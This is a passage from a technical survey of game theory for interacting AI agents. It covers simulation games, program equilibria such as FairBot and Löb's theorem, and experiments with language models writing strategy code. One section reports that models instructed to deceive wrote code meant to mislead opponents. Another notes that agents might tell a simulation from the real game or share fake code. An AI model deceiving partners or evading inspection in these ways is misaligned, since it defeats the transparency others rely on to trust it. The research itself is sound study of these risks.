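Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won because it had extra information. They gave an ordinary learner a count of outcomes within each game, and in Chicken it came out ahead in 80% of runs. But when they changed the opponent's starting tendencies, the same learner lost every time, while a shaper facing that opponent still won. They tested only one small model, which learned through changes to its weights rather than from what it read during a conversation.

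Evidence on adaptation within a conversation is less direct. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) pitted language models against 240 classical strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When the experimenters switched the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game, the models changed their own play within a few rounds. A partner who sticks to one strategy can lead a model without retraining it only if the model adapts in this way. However, the experimenters chose the switches, and no partner was trying to profit from them.

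### When both sides want to lead

If learning makes an agent a follower, the agent might prefer to commit first. Brown and colleagues asked when two players using no-swap-regret algorithms would both have no reason to switch. Together, these algorithms produce a correlated equilibrium over time, but a player that switches to its best commitment can get its Stackelberg value. Neither player has a reason to switch only if the correlated equilibrium already gives each of them at least that value. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player gains by switching.

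The yield-or-insist game has pure equilibria but fails the same test. Each player's Stackelberg value is 4, and no outcome gives the two players more than 6 in total, so at least one of them would gain by refusing to learn. But if both refuse and always insist, both get 0. The AT&T slides describe the same problem in their version of Chicken. They advise "Feign stupidity!" and call the choice of how to learn "meta-chicken".

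An agent can also adapt without best-responding. The Advantage Alignment agents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* play greedily when their opponent does, which is why the opponent trained against them learned to cooperate. Godfather relied on the same kind of threat. In Chicken, it earned less than Bully did against the Q-learners, but according to the slides, unlike Bully, it did not lose to a copy of itself.

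## What happens when only the partner can read or simulate the agent?

A partner who can run a copy of the agent before playing can learn how it behaves without observing it over many rounds. In 2023, Kovařík and colleagues modelled this as a simulation game, which adds one option to an ordinary payoff table. The partner can pay a cost c to learn which action the agent is about to take, then play a best response to it. The agent can't simulate the partner and doesn't find out whether the partner has simulated it. The same model covers a partner who reads the agent's code and works out what it will do. In *oracle games*, a variant from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), the partner pays for an attempt to learn the agent's action, and the attempt may fail.

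In a simulation game, the partner decides whether to simulate the agent, and the agent has to guess whether the partner will do so, whereas an agent that commits in a Stackelberg game knows the partner will see its choice.

### When simulation is worth its cost

Suppose the agent takes each action a with probability x(a), and w is the partner's payoff. The value of information is what the partner would gain by simulating if it cost nothing:

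value of information = Σ x(a) · [max over y of w(a, y)] − max over y of w(x, y)

The first term is the partner's expected payoff if it sees each action before replying, and the second is its expected payoff from the best single reply to the agent's whole mix of actions. If the agent plays the even mix in the yield-or-insist game, the two terms are 2.5 and 2, so the information is worth 0.5. If the agent always takes the same action and the partner expects it, the information is worth nothing.

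The partner always simulates if the information is worth more than c, and never does if it is worth less. So if the partner simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, the information must be worth exactly c.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that as the cost c of simulating falls, the partner's rate of simulation stays the same, apart from jumps at a finite number of values of c. The agent's probabilities of choosing each action change instead. The partner's rate stays the same because it has to keep the agent indifferent between its actions, and the agent's payoffs don't depend on c. The agent's probabilities have to keep the partner indifferent about simulating, so they change with c.

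If someone subsidises simulation, so that c is below zero, the partner always simulates. The agent then knows that the partner will see its action and best-respond to it, so the agent is a Stackelberg leader that can commit only to a pure strategy. If c is zero, the game can also have equilibria in which the partner doesn't always simulate.

### A game in which both sides gain

In the main example of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting a company's AI assistant manage the money. Alice is the partner, and the company, which instructs the AI, is the agent. If the AI cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it evenly. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with the partner's payoff first:

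| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Partner trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Partner walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the partner walks out in every equilibrium and both get 0. Now suppose the partner can simulate the agent by giving up 7 units of payoff. If the agent defects with probability d, the partner expects 25 − 125d from trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 from simulating, because after simulating it trusts only when the agent is about to cooperate. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so the agent defects with probability 7/100.

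The agent gets 25 from cooperating, whether or not the partner simulates. If the partner simulates with probability s, the agent gets an average of 150(1 − s) from defecting, since defection succeeds only when the partner trusts without simulating. The two payoffs are equal when s = 5/6. In this equilibrium, the partner averages 16.25 and the agent 25, compared with 0 each before. If the cost of simulating halves to 3.5, the partner still simulates five times in six, but the agent defects only 3.5% of the time and the partner's average rises to 20.6.

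Simulation helps in two ways. The partner avoids the defectors it catches, which *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls screening. The agent also usually cooperates because the partner might simulate it, which the paper calls disciplining.

The option to simulate doesn't guarantee this outcome, because in another equilibrium the agent defects at least 72% of the time and the partner walks out without simulating. But Kovařík and colleagues proved that a broad class of games has an equilibrium that is better for both players when simulating reduces the partner's payoff by a small enough amount. In these games, the agent's best pure commitment would make both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game, so the only obstacle is that the partner can't trust the agent.

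### Games in which someone loses

Other games give different results:

| Game | Partner, no simulation | Partner, simulation | Agent, no simulation | Agent, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, c = 7 | 0 | 16.25 | 0 | 25 |
| Guess the number, c = 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Commitment game, slight subsidy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint project, cheap simulation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the guessing game, each player picks a whole number, here from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the agent pays the partner 1, and otherwise the partner pays the agent 1. Without simulation, the agent picks at random and the partner matches its number one time in ten. With simulation, the partner matches it every time. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in every zero-sum game, simulation leaves the partner with at least its value of the game and the agent with at most its own. Here, simulation lowers the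 agent's payoff by 1.8 but raises the partner's by only 0.8, because the partner has to pay for simulation.

In the commitment game, the agent benefits and the partner loses. The partner's payoff comes first:

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Partner plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Partner plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is Conitzer's game with the roles reversed and one payoff changed. Without simulation, the agent plays Left, which pays it 1 more than Right whatever the partner does. The partner plays Down, so the partner gets 2 and the agent gets 1. If the partner always simulates, it answers Left with Down and Right with Up. The agent then gets 1 from Left and 2 from Right, so it plays Right, and the partner gets only 1.

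When simulation is free, this is a second equilibrium. The original one also remains, and disappears only if someone subsidises simulation. But being able to simulate can leave the partner worse off even when c is positive. If c is 0.1, in one equilibrium the partner simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the agent plays Right 95% of the time. The partner then averages 0.95, less than half of what it gets when it can't simulate.

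The last game in the table is a joint project that benefits both sides only if the agent can keep a secret. The partner proposes a business, and if the agent accepts, each makes 100. The agent puts its share in an account with a four-letter password. The partner can try to guess the password and steal the money, which raises its payoff to 200 if it succeeds but sends it to prison if it fails. With almost 457,000 possible passwords, the partner doesn't try. If it could learn the password for less than 100, it would steal the money. The agent would expect this and turn down the project, so both would get nothing.

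Sometimes both sides do best when simulation is possible but expensive. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which the agent can offer either the joint project or an unfair guessing game that costs the partner 150 if it can't simulate. If simulation is impossible, the partner refuses to play because it expects the unfair game. If simulation is free, the agent refuses to play because the partner would steal its money. If simulation costs 101, it is slightly too expensive to use just for stealing the password, but still worth using to guard against the unfair game. In equilibrium, the partner then simulates a quarter of the time, and the agent nearly always offers the joint project. The partner averages about 100 and the agent 75.

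### Why more information can hurt the partner

Extra information can hurt a player in a game, although it can't hurt someone deciding alone, who can always ignore it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, using two firms that each decide how much to produce. When production is free and the market price is 1 minus total output, firms that choose simultaneously each produce 1/3 and earn 0.111. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first produces 1/2 and earns 0.125, while the second produces 1/4 and earns 0.0625.

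The first firm produces more because it knows that the second will see its output. The second would like to act as if it hadn't looked, but can't credibly do so, because once it knows the first firm's output, its best response is to cut its own.

An adviser can cause the same problem. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI privately gives a defender extra information. Once the attacker has chosen its move, this information raises the defender's payoff from 1 to 2. But the attacker chose that move because it knew about the AI, and without the AI the defender would have got 3. The AI could have prevented the loss by committing in advance to reveal nothing.

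Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that such examples compare equilibria of two different games. If both situations are parts of a single larger game, a player who alone receives better information can't end up worse off in equilibrium. The partner's loss in the commitment game is still real, but it happens because the agent expects the partner to simulate it. If the partner could simulate without the agent suspecting, the agent would still play Left and the partner would still get 2.

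### Learning the probabilities or the action

In the cases so far, simulation reveals the agent's action, including the result of any random draw. A partner might instead learn only the agent's probabilities, for example because the agent uses a source of randomness that the partner can't copy.

In matching pennies, as in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move with equal probability can safely reveal those probabilities, but it loses every time if the partner can predict each move. To stay unpredictable, the program also has to toss the coin itself during the game. If its owner instead tosses a coin beforehand to choose between a program that always plays heads and one that always plays tails, a partner who reads the submitted program's probabilities knows what it will play.

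In the yield-or-insist game, an agent that plays the even mix can benefit from being predictable. If the partner sees the result of the toss, each side gets 2.5 instead of 2.

However, an agent that expects the partner to look has no reason to keep playing the even mix. If it is sure the partner will look, it insists and gets 4. If the partner has to pay 0.1 to see the agent's action, the game has three equilibria:

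| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always insists | Always yields | 4 | 1 |
| Always yields | Always insists | 1 | 4 |
| Yields 90% of the time | Insists without looking 75% of the time, otherwise looks | 1 | 3.6 |

The equilibrium that gave each side 2 no longer exists, because the partner would gain 0.5 from seeing the agent's action and lose only 0.1 by looking. In the new equilibrium, the agent gets only its security value. It occasionally insists, which succeeds if the partner looks and backs down, but the partner looks too rarely for insisting to give the agent more than yielding would. The agent can rely on the leader's advantage only if it is sure that the partner will look.

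With a subsidy, only the first row remains. Not counting the subsidy, the partner then gets 3 less, 1 less or the same as in the original game, depending on which of that game's equilibria is used for comparison. In other games, the partner can gain. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two cafés and prefer different ones. Each gets 2 at their favourite café, 1 at the other and 0 if they miss each other. In the mixed equilibrium, they average only 0.67 each because they often miss each other. If the partner always simulates, the agent goes to its own favourite café and the partner follows, so the partner gets 1 and the agent 2.

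If the partner can learn only the agent's action probabilities, and has some payoff deducted for doing so, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium. In each one, the partner already expects those probabilities, so it would lose payoff without learning anything new. Simulation can therefore add equilibria in this case, but it can't remove the bad ones.

### Trust when the agent can randomise

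In their 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues ask whether simulation still builds trust if the partner learns only the probabilities of the agent's actions. In their version of the trust game, each side gets 20 if the partner trusts and the agent cooperates. If the agent defects instead, it gets 100 and the partner loses 100. Both get 0 if the partner walks out, and simulating lowers the partner's payoff by 2.

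An agent that always cooperates could defect 1% of the time without losing the partner's trust, because a partner who saw this would still expect to profit. The same reasoning lets the agent defect more often, until it cooperates only 83.3% of the time and the partner just breaks even by trusting it. At 85%, the partner would also recover the cost of simulating, which is 2. But it has already paid that cost when it decides whether to trust, so it will trust any agent that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time. The agent therefore cooperates no more than that, and the partner stops simulating because it can't recover the cost. The only equilibrium outcome is again for the partner to walk out.

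Kovařík and colleagues proved that this kind of simulation can't improve the outcome for both sides in any game where the agent sees the partner's choice before acting, provided the agent never picks a reply that is worse for both than another available reply. Such an agent can make one choice look just attractive enough for the partner to take it, while leaving the partner no more than its security value. The partner then wouldn't gain enough from simulating to offset the payoff it gives up to do so.

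This result depends on the partner always best-responding to what it learns. If the partner could commit to simulating and to walking out on any agent that ever defects, the agent would do best by always cooperating, and the partner would get 18 and the agent 20. Both papers rule out threats like this, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that the assumption limits where its results apply.

The follow-up identifies three situations in which learning the probabilities does help:

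- **The partner can trust the agent partially.** Suppose the partner can also choose a safer arrangement that pays each side 10 if the agent cooperates, and costs the partner 25 if it defects, with the agent gaining the same amount. The agent can't tell which arrangement it is in. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, a partner who simulates will switch to the safer arrangement, which would cut the agent's payoff from 29 to 12. At 88%, full trust still earns the partner 5.9, enough to cover the cost of simulating. In equilibrium, the agent submits this program 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. The partner simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partially. The partner averages 3.4 and the agent 17.2.
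- **The players must also coordinate.** Suppose they have to pick the same one of several projects before trust comes into play, and they have different favourites. Without simulation, both opt out. With it, the agent can usually submit a program for the partner's favourite project and sometimes one for its own. The partner simulates some of the time to find out which, and both do better than by opting out.
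- **The agent has a secret to keep.** In the password example, the agent can generate its password at random during the game. A partner who knows only the probabilities can't steal the money, so the joint project can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct a game in which learning the probabilities lets both sides gain but learning the action does not.

No simple test can sort all games in this way. Kovařík and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether learning the probabilities adds an equilibrium better than all the original ones. This holds whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them, or for their combined payoff. The problem is also hard in general when the partner learns the action instead. But if the payoffs in a table are all different and have no special relationship to one another, a computer can find every equilibrium for the case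 where simulating reduces the partner's payoff only slightly, in time proportional to the size of the table.

These results are theoretical. In 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* noted that researchers had yet to study mutual transparency and simulation among strategic agents in the real world. The 2023 paper also warns that an agent's owner might share fake code or change the code after sharing it, and that the agent might be able to tell a simulation from the real game.

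### When being readable makes an agent exploitable

If the partner is certain to see the agent's action, the agent can get at most what a leader limited to pure strategies would get. Compared with when the partner can't look, the agent gains in the trust game, where cooperating can get it 25 instead of 0, and in the commitment game, where it can get 2 instead of 1. It loses in the guessing game, where it gets −1 whatever number it picks instead of an average of 0.8, and in the joint project, where it can get only 0 instead of 100. It loses in these two games because its earlier payoff depended on the partner being unable to predict a number or a password.

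An agent that needs to be unpredictable can still let the partner see its probabilities. By the theorem of von Stengel and Zamir, an agent that chooses its mix knowing that the partner will read it can do at least as well in a two-player game as in simultaneous play, apart from the problems with ties described earlier. A policy designed for partners who can't read it has no such guarantee and may do much worse, as always yielding does in the yield-or-insist game.

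The partner can gain or lose from its access to the agent's policy, depending on how the agent acts when it expects the partner to look. In the trust game, the agent becomes more cooperative, while in the commitment game it switches to an action that gives the partner a lower payoff. *Positive value of information in games* describes a class of games in which better information helps everyone. In these games, a single outcome gives every player their highest available payoff, so no player can use another's knowledge to steer the game towards a different outcome.

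*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) models programs that see each other only in part, and points out that a program can reward or punish another only for what it can see. The same limit applies when only the partner can read or simulate the agent. If the agent can start defecting without changing anything the partner sees, looking gives the partner no more reason to trust it.

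## What happens when both sides can read each other's programs?

If the agent can read the partner as well, each side's action can depend on how the other would act. Game theorists model this as a program game. Each player submits a computer program without seeing the other player's. Each program then receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. If p is the agent's program and q the partner's, let p(q) be the action p takes after reading q. The agent's payoff is then

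u(p(q), q(p))

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the central example in the 1980s. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls program games a natural model for AI agents that interact, because programs can be transparent to each other in a way that people can't.

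### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and neither commits before the other.

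Tennenholtz used the same idea to prove a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff the players can reach in equilibrium. The theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is that a pair of payoffs is reachable if and only if the players can produce it with independent mixed strategies and each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. With two players, this is the security value. To reach a given outcome, each program plays its strategy for that outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise punishes the other player.

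Some of these outcomes are very unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 34% of the time, as long as each finds the expected code in the other. The first player gets 1.02 and the second gets 3.66. The first player still has no reason to switch, because any other program would get that player at most 1.

In the yield-or-insist game, mutual yielding becomes stable if both players submit a program that yields to its exact copy and insists against everything else. Each gets 3, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1. But mutual transparency doesn't remove the unequal outcomes, in which the side that insists gets 4 and the side that yields gets 1. For example, if the agent's program always yields and the partner's always insists, neither player can gain by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency,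 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that every pure Nash equilibrium survives in this way, through programs that ignore what they read.

Copy-matching programs are also brittle. If someone adds a comment to one program, or writes one in Python and the other in C++, the two no longer match. They then defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 1 each, and both insist in the yield-or-insist game and get 0.

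### Searching for a proof of cooperation

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also be used to express statements about programs.

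FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It also cooperates with a copy of itself, which is harder to predict. Each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, so it may seem that neither can go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them gave the wrong answer at first.

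The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It concerns statements of the form "if P is provable, then P is true". One might expect a formal system to prove this for every P, as a way of vouching for its own proofs. Löb showed that the system can prove it only for those P that it can also prove outright. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". Then:

1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its copy cooperates. So if P is provable, P is true.
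2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code, so Peano Arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove P itself.
4. Both copies find a proof of P and cooperate.

FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, so two copies of it cooperate, even though mutual defection may look just as consistent. Under the reverse rule, a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, and it ends up defecting against its copy.

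The argument also works for programs that aren't identical. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". If A is provable, the second program cooperates, and if B is provable, the first does. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable, as before. Two versions of FairBot can therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often even if they use different axioms.

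FairBot as described is an idealisation, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. Critch analysed a version that checks only proofs below a fixed length and proved that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

Barasz and colleagues also wanted a program that takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. For the second proof, it may also assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, but it defects against a program that always cooperates, so it gets 4 instead of 3.

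### Running the other program

Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead run the other program and copy its action. But if both do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever stops.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a solution from 2019 called the ε-grounded FairBot. This program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, they run each other in a chain. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so a chain lasts 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that action, so both players always cooperate.

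The outright cooperation gives a defector a small gain. Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε and the defector gets 1 + 3ε, or 0.95 and 1.15 when ε is 0.05. The partner would get 3 by cooperating, so defecting is still worse for it as long as ε is below two-thirds.

Oesterheld proved that this program also cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the ε-grounded program will too, so Löb's theorem applies, as it does when FairBot faces a copy of itself. PrudentBot also cooperates with both, if it tolerates the small chance that the ε-grounded program cooperates with a constant defector. Programmers therefore don't have to agree on the code, or even on whether to use proofs or simulations. This answers much of the objection that program equilibria are brittle, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The copy-matching program still defects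 against all these programs.

Simulation is harder with three players because each program has to run two others. Each of those runs starts almost two more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. The programs can then reach any feasible outcome in which every player gets more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

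### Simulating the whole interaction

The players could also watch a simulation of their own meeting before they act. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that a single simulation doesn't help the players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have seen it know they are in the real game and that their actions can no longer affect what the other does, so they defect.

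Kovařík and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device has a small chance, such as 1%, of not starting another simulation. Agents can see the simulations below them but can't tell whether they are being simulated themselves. They care only about the payoffs in the real game.

Suppose every agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection in a simulation below it. An agent considering defection has a 1% chance of being in the real game, where defecting would gain it 1, and a 99% chance of being in a simulation. If it defects in a simulation, every level above it will see the defection and defect, so its real counterpart will get 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore changes the expected payoff by 0.01 − 1.98 = −1.97, so the agent cooperates.

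Kovařík and colleagues proved that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and later rounds count for slightly less. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, and it too allows unfair outcomes. For example, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect permanently if the other refuses. Kovařík and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if they all do better with it than without it.

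### Exploitability as a worst case over programs

In a program game, the agent's program p may face any program q. Its exploitability therefore depends on a worst case over partner programs:

lowest payoff of p = min over q of u(p(q), q(p))

If this is below the agent's security value, p exposes the agent to losses that it could have avoided.

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable in the Prisoner's Dilemma if no program can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot meets this standard as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that the other program cooperates, so the other program does cooperate. If it finds no proof, it defects. Either way it gets at least 1, which is the security value. Even a cleverer partner can't exploit FairBot, because no program can make a false statement provable.

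This guarantee doesn't carry over to the yield-or-insist game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot punishes by defecting, which is also its safest action. The corresponding program in the yield-or-insist game yields if it finds a proof that its partner will yield, and otherwise insists. It gets 3 against a copy of itself, but 0 against a program that always insists, where yielding would have gotten it 1.

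The agent could also submit a program that best-responds to the partner's code. It insists if it can prove that the partner will yield, and otherwise yields. This program never gets less than 1. It gets 3 against a copy of itself, because neither copy can prove that the other will yield. If they could, both would insist, and the proof would be false. But the partner can submit a program that ignores its input and always insists. The best-responding program reads this code and yields, so the agent gets 1 and the partner gets 4, just as when the partner commits first.

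The table compares six programs for the yield-or-insist game. The last two columns assume that the partner submits the program that earns it the most against the agent's:

| Agent's program | Agent's lowest payoff against any program | Agent's payoff against partner's best program | Partner's payoff with its best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Best-responds to what it reads | 1 | 1 | 4 |
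| Always insists | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Yields only to its exact copy | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Yields only if it can prove the partner yields | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Yields outright 5% of the time, otherwise copies a simulation | 0.05 | 3 | 3 |

No program can both guarantee the agent its security value of 1 and keep the partner from getting 4. To get 1 against a program that always insists, the agent has to yield every time, and then the partner gets 4. Programs that keep the partner from getting 4 therefore clash with partners that always insist, as does an agent that refuses to give in to threats.

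### Which programs survive in a population

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs fare against one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each reads the other's exact code. They proved the results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In their version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player −1. One program exploits another if it defects while the other cooperates:

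| Program | Cooperates if | Payoff with its copy | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 2 | DefectBot, DBot, EBot |
| DefectBot | Never | 0 | None |
| TitForTatBot | The other cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | OBot |
| DBot | The other defects against DefectBot | 0 | DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot* |
| OBot | The other cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | None |
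| EBot | The other defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or EBot | 2 | TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot* |
| DupocBot | It finds a proof that the other cooperates | 2 | None |
| CupodBot | It finds no proof that the other defects | 0 | DupocBot |

*These two results assume a particular answer to an open question about how long certain proofs must be.*

In a population of CooperateBots, a newcomer running DefectBot, DBot or EBot can spread because it gets 3 against the residents, who get 2 from each other. OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots in the same way. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. None of the eight programs does better against DupocBot than DupocBot does against itself.

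None of the eight programs exploits OBot either, but only because the list is short. A program that cooperates with CooperateBot and DefectBot but defects against OBot would exploit OBot. DupocBot's protection covers every possible program because it follows from the soundness of the proof system.

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, yet it defects against its copy and loses to DupocBot. The loss to DupocBot settles a question that *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) left open. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and that the same swap turns any valid proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other, and since nothing can exploit DupocBot, it must be the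 one that defects.

Duclaux and colleagues also found all the equilibria among the eight programs, including those in which players choose programs at random. They fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and each submits DupocBot with a probability of at least one-ninth. The second has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which players choose randomly among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot and get an average payoff of 1.5. In the third, both players always defect.

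They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population reached full cooperation, in most cases with DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all surviving. The share reaching full cooperation was 97.5% with a list of ten programs, and 95.9% with the original eight if the open question has the opposite answer. Selecting an equilibrium was easy in this game because both players prefer the cooperative one to the other two, whereas players in the yield-or-insist game disagree about which unequal outcome is better.

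### Programs that AI systems learn or write

Neural networks learn numerical parameters instead of searching for proofs. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, model players whose chance of cooperating depends on their own parameter plus γ times the other player's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own parameter to raise its own payoff. If both start out cooperating about half the time, cooperation increases when γ exceeds

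γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting alone and S from cooperating alone. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, γ* is one-third. For the yield-or-insist game it is 0, so any positive γ initially pushes both players towards yielding. But players that had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response at all, did not reliably find cooperation.

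Language models can read and write ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well models understand it. They gave models the code for 239 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness.

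Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs that played against each other. Each program received its opponent's code while playing. After each ten-round match, each model saw the results and its opponent's latest program, then wrote a new program. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

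The deceptive agents made the most exploitation attempts and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones, whose programs often included defences. In simulated populations playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive agents could persist. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the payoff-maximisers took over.

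These tests only matched one model's programs against one another, so they don't show the worst that any program could do to those programs. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match, and later mostly responded to its past moves.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to improve programs against a known opponent. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using the payoffs and automatic test results. The players take turns doing this. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task on a grid. In those games the players largely want the same thing, so best-responding is safe, unlike in the yield-or-insist game.

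### Too many equilibria, and private information

The folk theorem allows many equilibria but gives the players no way to choose between them. In the yield-or-insist game, if each player writes a program for the equilibrium it prefers, the two can clash even though each can read the other's code.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) propose programs that can renegotiate. If two programs would otherwise clash, they can switch to an outcome that both players prefer, such as tossing a coin to decide who yields. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players who choose such programs in their own interest can secure a minimum payoff without first agreeing on a particular improvement. Renegotiation limits the damage from a clash only if the other program can renegotiate too, so it doesn't help against a program that always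 insists.

Private information is a further obstacle, because a program's code may not reveal everything its owner knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries disputing territory. The first offers a split without knowing how strong the second country's army is. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers less than a strong opponent would accept, and such an opponent goes to war. The second country could prevent this by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

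DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let programs reveal private information conditionally. The second country's program admits the inspectors only if the first country's program will not use what they find for an attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this case, which covers every outcome that no player could improve on without making another worse off, provided each player expects at least what it would get if the others punished it. They also extend the ε-grounded FairBot to build programs that approximately achieve these outcomes. The result requires that players can verify what others disclose, so a country can refuse to reveal its strength but can't lie about it.

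## How accurate must observation be to matter?

In a Stackelberg game, the follower sees exactly what the leader has committed to, and in a program game, each side reads the code the other will run. In practice, a signal may be wrong, observing may take effort or money, a player may learn only part of a program, or an owner may show one program and run another. In theory, even a tiny flaw can eliminate a first mover's advantage, but whether it does depends largely on how sure the agent already is of what its partner will do.

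### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether moving first still helps when the second player sees the move imperfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, reproduces the payoffs from Bagwell's example. They create the same incentives as Conitzer's game, so the table uses the same names for the actions, with the partner's payoff first:

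| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
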